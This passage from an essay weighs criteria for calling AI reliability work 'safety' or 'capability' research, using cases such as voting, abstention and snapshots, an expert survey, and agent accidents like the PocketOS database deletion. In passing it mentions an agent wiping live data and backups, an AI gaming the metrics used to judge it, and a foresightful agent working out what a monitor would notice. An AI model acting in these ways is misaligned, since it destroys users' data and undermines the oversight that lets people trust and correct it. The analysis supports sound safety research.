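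An agent can also make fewer wrong deletions simply by completing fewer tasks. If the abstaining agent had turned down tasks at random until it completed only 775, it would still have made about 19 wrong deletions. It made eight, so it must have been stopping more often on tasks where it would have made a wrong deletion.

The team couldn't be confident that foresight had helped, because getting only 10 deletions by chance when the trend predicts 16 is not very unusual. With 10,000 tasks, the same rates would give 100 deletions instead of 160, which would be hard to explain by chance.

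The formula can give a useless agent the best score. An agent that refuses every task completes none and deletes nothing. If the trend held that far, it would predict 84 deletions for this agent, which would then show a gain of 84, by far the best result. Researchers therefore also have to set a minimum number of completed tasks.

### What to keep fixed

The result for voting depends on what the researchers test. Voting doesn't change the underlying model, so the model would get the same score on a science exam taken without voting. A team that reported only that score could present voting as pure safety work. But with voting, the agent can complete much longer tasks, so a fair comparison has to test the whole agent.

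Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of engineers' principles for safe design includes redundancy, which means using several similar components so that no single failure is fatal. Voting is a form of redundancy, so it follows a safety principle even though it mostly adds capability.

Confirmation depends on a person, so the comparison also needs a realistic estimate of how many mistakes that person catches. The invented result of four wrong deletions assumes that the reviewer catches 16 of the 20 mistakes. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, wrong deletions would fall only from 20 to about 17.

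Some real experiments come close to this design. In one experiment, training a small model to report missing tools made it invent tool calls less often but also lowered its score on ordinary tool tasks, so greater capability can't explain the improvement. This doesn't settle whether the trade was worthwhile, since a customer might reasonably prefer the more capable model and check its work.

Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep making such comparisons once a benchmark is popular. The exception they mention is research on detecting inputs unlike a model's training data, where people commonly hold the model constant. So the practice can last, at least where reviewers expect it.

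The comparison is of little use for projects that don't change an agent, such as publishing a benchmark. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against requiring safety researchers to show a direct link between their work and a particular failure, because accidents also have indirect causes, like poor monitoring tools or safety features that cost too much. On that view, a benchmark could prevent accidents by changing what developers and buyers pay attention to, even though no experiment on a single model would detect that effect.

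### Intent and competence

Christiano's distinction between trying and succeeding suggests another criterion. Research is safety work if it changes what an agent is trying to do, and capability work if it makes the agent better at doing it. An advantage of this criterion is that it stays relevant as agents improve, because competence can make a bad aim more dangerous. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page of review questions for students, gives the example of an AI that gets better at optimization and uses that skill to game the metrics people judge it by.

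Ren and colleagues are skeptical of this distinction. They include a version of it, between what an AI can do and how easily people can direct it, in a list of "dubious" intuitive arguments. Tests meant to show whether a model does what people want often measure how capable it is instead. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, models' ratings had a 62.1% correlation with general capability. This is a flaw in the tests and doesn't show that intent and competence are the same thing.

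A more serious problem is that many safeguards change neither an agent's aims nor its skill. Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control requires AI systems to have sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and an environment that gives them the opportunity. A company that uses permissions to keep its agent out of the live database changes only the environment, so this criterion can't classify one of the most obvious safety measures.

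### Neglect and total risk

Whether companies would do the work anyway is useful for choosing between projects, but it would make a poor definition of safety work, although some people would use it that way. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to all deletions only after the PocketOS accident. Under this definition, the extension stopped counting as safety work once Railway wanted it, even though it would have protected the same data before the accident.

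Companies may also be neglecting the use of a safeguard rather than the research behind it. Casper and Mindermann observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and they call for stronger incentives to adopt those methods. A grant to develop better snapshots wouldn't help a company that never turns snapshots on.

Under the most ambitious criterion, work is safety work if it lowers the total risk from AI, including risks from how people respond to it. Total risk is what most people ultimately care about, and the criterion covers backups, benchmarks and changes to an agent's goals. But nobody can measure a project's effect on total risk when the project starts. The criterion is also too broad to define safety research. If a rise in electricity prices halved the use of agents, there would probably be fewer accidents, but nobody would call the price rise safety research.

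*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophy paper, illustrates an extreme version of the worry about total risk with a rock climber who is certain to fall eventually. With better equipment, the climber just falls from higher up. Similarly, if an AI disaster is certain, and more powerful AI does more damage when it fails, then safety measures that let people build more powerful AI before the disaster could make it worse. The paper presents this as a challenge to common assumptions and discusses three replies, which it calls optimism, mitigation and holism.

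This argument depends mostly on a fall being certain. If better equipment cuts the chance of a fall from 50% to 5% but makes any fall five times as bad, the expected harm is halved. The argument also applies more to voting than to snapshots. Voting resembles a stronger grip, which takes the climber higher. Snapshots are more like a rope, because they make a fall less harmful, although a climber with a rope may attempt a harder route.

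### The verdicts

In this table, "yes" means that the work is safety work by that criterion. The answers in the column on aims apply if the people doing the work want to prevent accidents.

| Work | Aims to prevent harm | Score doesn't follow capability | Safer on a fixed model, but no more capable | Changes what the agent tries to do | Companies neglect it | Lowers total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
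| Voting | Yes | No | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Abstention | Yes | Depends on the metric | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Probably |
| Confirmation | Yes | Unclear | Yes, with an attentive reviewer | Only if it is a trained habit | No | Probably |
| Containment | Yes | No score to test | Yes, unless the agent uses the snapshots | No | Mostly no | Probably |
| Foresight | Yes | Probably not | No | No | No | Unclear |
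| Benchmark | Yes | Partly | No agent to compare | No | Partly | Depends on who uses it |

No case meets every criterion, and containment is the most revealing one. Almost everyone would call backups and narrow permissions safety measures, yet they fail on intent because they don't change the agent's aims, and they mostly fail on neglect because companies have good reasons to pay for them. A criterion that excludes such ordinary safeguards is probably measuring something other than safety. Neglect helps a charity decide where its money is needed, and intent matters to someone worried about AI with harmful goals, but neither is a good general test of whether work makes anybody safer.

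Some of the disagreement over abstention comes from the choice of metric, and researchers can resolve that part by reporting calibration and discrimination separately instead of relying on the Brier score. The training's effect on capability is harder to settle. An agent can act on its uncertainty, while a chatbot can only answer or decline, so the same training could pass the stricter fixed-model test for a chatbot and fail it for an agent.

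Foresight is difficult to classify for a different reason, which is that the skill itself has good and bad uses. The PocketOS agent might have left the storage volume alone if it had predicted that deleting it would destroy the live database and the backups. But an agent that predicts consequences well can also work out which actions a monitor would notice. Better metrics won't resolve this, because someone still has to judge whether careless agents or scheming ones are the bigger danger.

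The benchmark's effect depends on how buyers and developers use it. If buyers use it to keep unreliable agents away from important data, it limits the damage those agents can do. If developers try to raise the overall score, the easiest way may be to make agents succeed more often, because the predictability part of the Princeton index closely tracks success. The researchers can reduce this incentive a little by reporting separate scores for damage and for recognizing likely failures, which give developers less credit for general capability than a single combined score does.

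Voting is the closest to plain capability work, with a clear "yes" only on the team's aims. That doesn't make it harmful, and it might prevent more accidents at a company with an error-prone agent than anything else on the list. But a team that sought safety funding because voting reduces errors would have to explain why a more capable model wouldn't bring the same benefit.

### Whether to drop the label

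Some people think the labels "safety" and "capability" are too crude to be worth arguing about, because either one can leave out some of a project's effects. They would instead list the project's effects on each risk and benefit, then judge whether it is good for humanity on balance. One of their examples is research on supervising AI whose work people can't easily check. Better supervision makes it less likely that training gives an AI the wrong goals, but it also makes AI more useful to companies, which could bring other dangers sooner, such as misuse or an arms race.

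A list of voting's effects might include fewer accidents per task, more tasks done without supervision, criminals able to carry out longer plans, and somewhat faster AI research. Such a list is more informative than the label "safety" or "capability". Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a similar tool for safety papers, a form called an X-Risk Sheet that helps researchers analyze how their work affects existential risk.

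Lists create problems for funders, however. A foundation that raised its money for AI safety has promised its donors to spend it on AI safety. It can't keep that promise if it funds any project whose benefits exceed its harms, because that would include much medical research. It would also have to analyze every application in depth. Spending six hours on each of 300 applications, for example, would take 1,800 hours. Rejecting the clearly unsuitable ones in ten minutes each would save most of that time.

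Counting speculative effects would also make safety claims harder to review. Reviewers can check a claim that a method made the same model safer without making it more capable, and reject the paper if the claim is false, but they can't check whether a method will make an arms race slightly less likely. Safetywashing would become easier too, since almost any project has some speculative effect that sounds good.

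A list of effects also doesn't show how to weigh them. Two reviewers could agree on every effect of voting and still disagree about whether to fund it, because one cares more about lost databases and the other about AI that escapes human control.

The people who propose lists would still allow "safety research" as an honorary title for work that is better for humanity than most other research. The title would then depend on what other researchers are doing. A backup tool could lose it because others came up with better projects, even though the tool protected as much data as before.

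Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to keep the "safety" label but make it matter less. In their view, funders should be open to research that doesn't mention catastrophe, and AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. A label this broad would exclude projects with no connection to harm from AI, and funders would compare the rest on their merits.

A short factual statement about a particular method is often more useful than a label or a long list. In the invented abstention example, the team could report that, on the same model, wrong deletions fell by 60% and completed tasks by 3%. A reviewer can check those figures, and a funder can judge what the change is worth.

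### What experts ranked highest

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) show in *Expert Survey* what researchers prioritize when they aren't asked to sort research into safety and capability. They invited 515 researchers to rate some of 105 technical areas, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. The team called the subject "AI assurance and reliability" in the questionnaire and "AI reliability and security" in the published report, but the areas included much of what other people call AI safety, such as deception by AI.

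For each area, respondents rated two statements from 1 to 5. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or over $10 billion in economic damage. The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to score how promising each area was, with a maximum of 25.

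| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| 2 | Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| 3 | Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
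| 5 | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 |
| 14 | Better evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 |
| 35 | Measuring a model's uncertainty | 3.75 | 3.75 | 14.06 |

The experts clearly favored measuring and monitoring AI over improving its behavior directly. That is encouraging for the benchmark, since better evaluation methods ranked 14th and respondents agreed unusually closely about them. It is less encouraging for abstention, which depends on a model's ability to recognize its own uncertainty. But the accidents at Replit and PocketOS would have fallen far below the threshold for severe harm, so a funder concerned with everyday losses could reasonably rank the areas differently.

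The exact order means little because respondents rated only areas they knew, which left many areas with just a few ratings. Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, the area would have fallen to sixth place. The result for monitoring agents is somewhat firmer, with nine ratings on each question. The survey took place before most of the accidents and attacks involving agents in 2025 and 2026, so a new one might give different results.

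One respondent worried that even the top-ranked area, research on predicting new abilities, would help people build more capable AI, and that this could offset its safety benefits. The same problem makes reliability work hard to classify.
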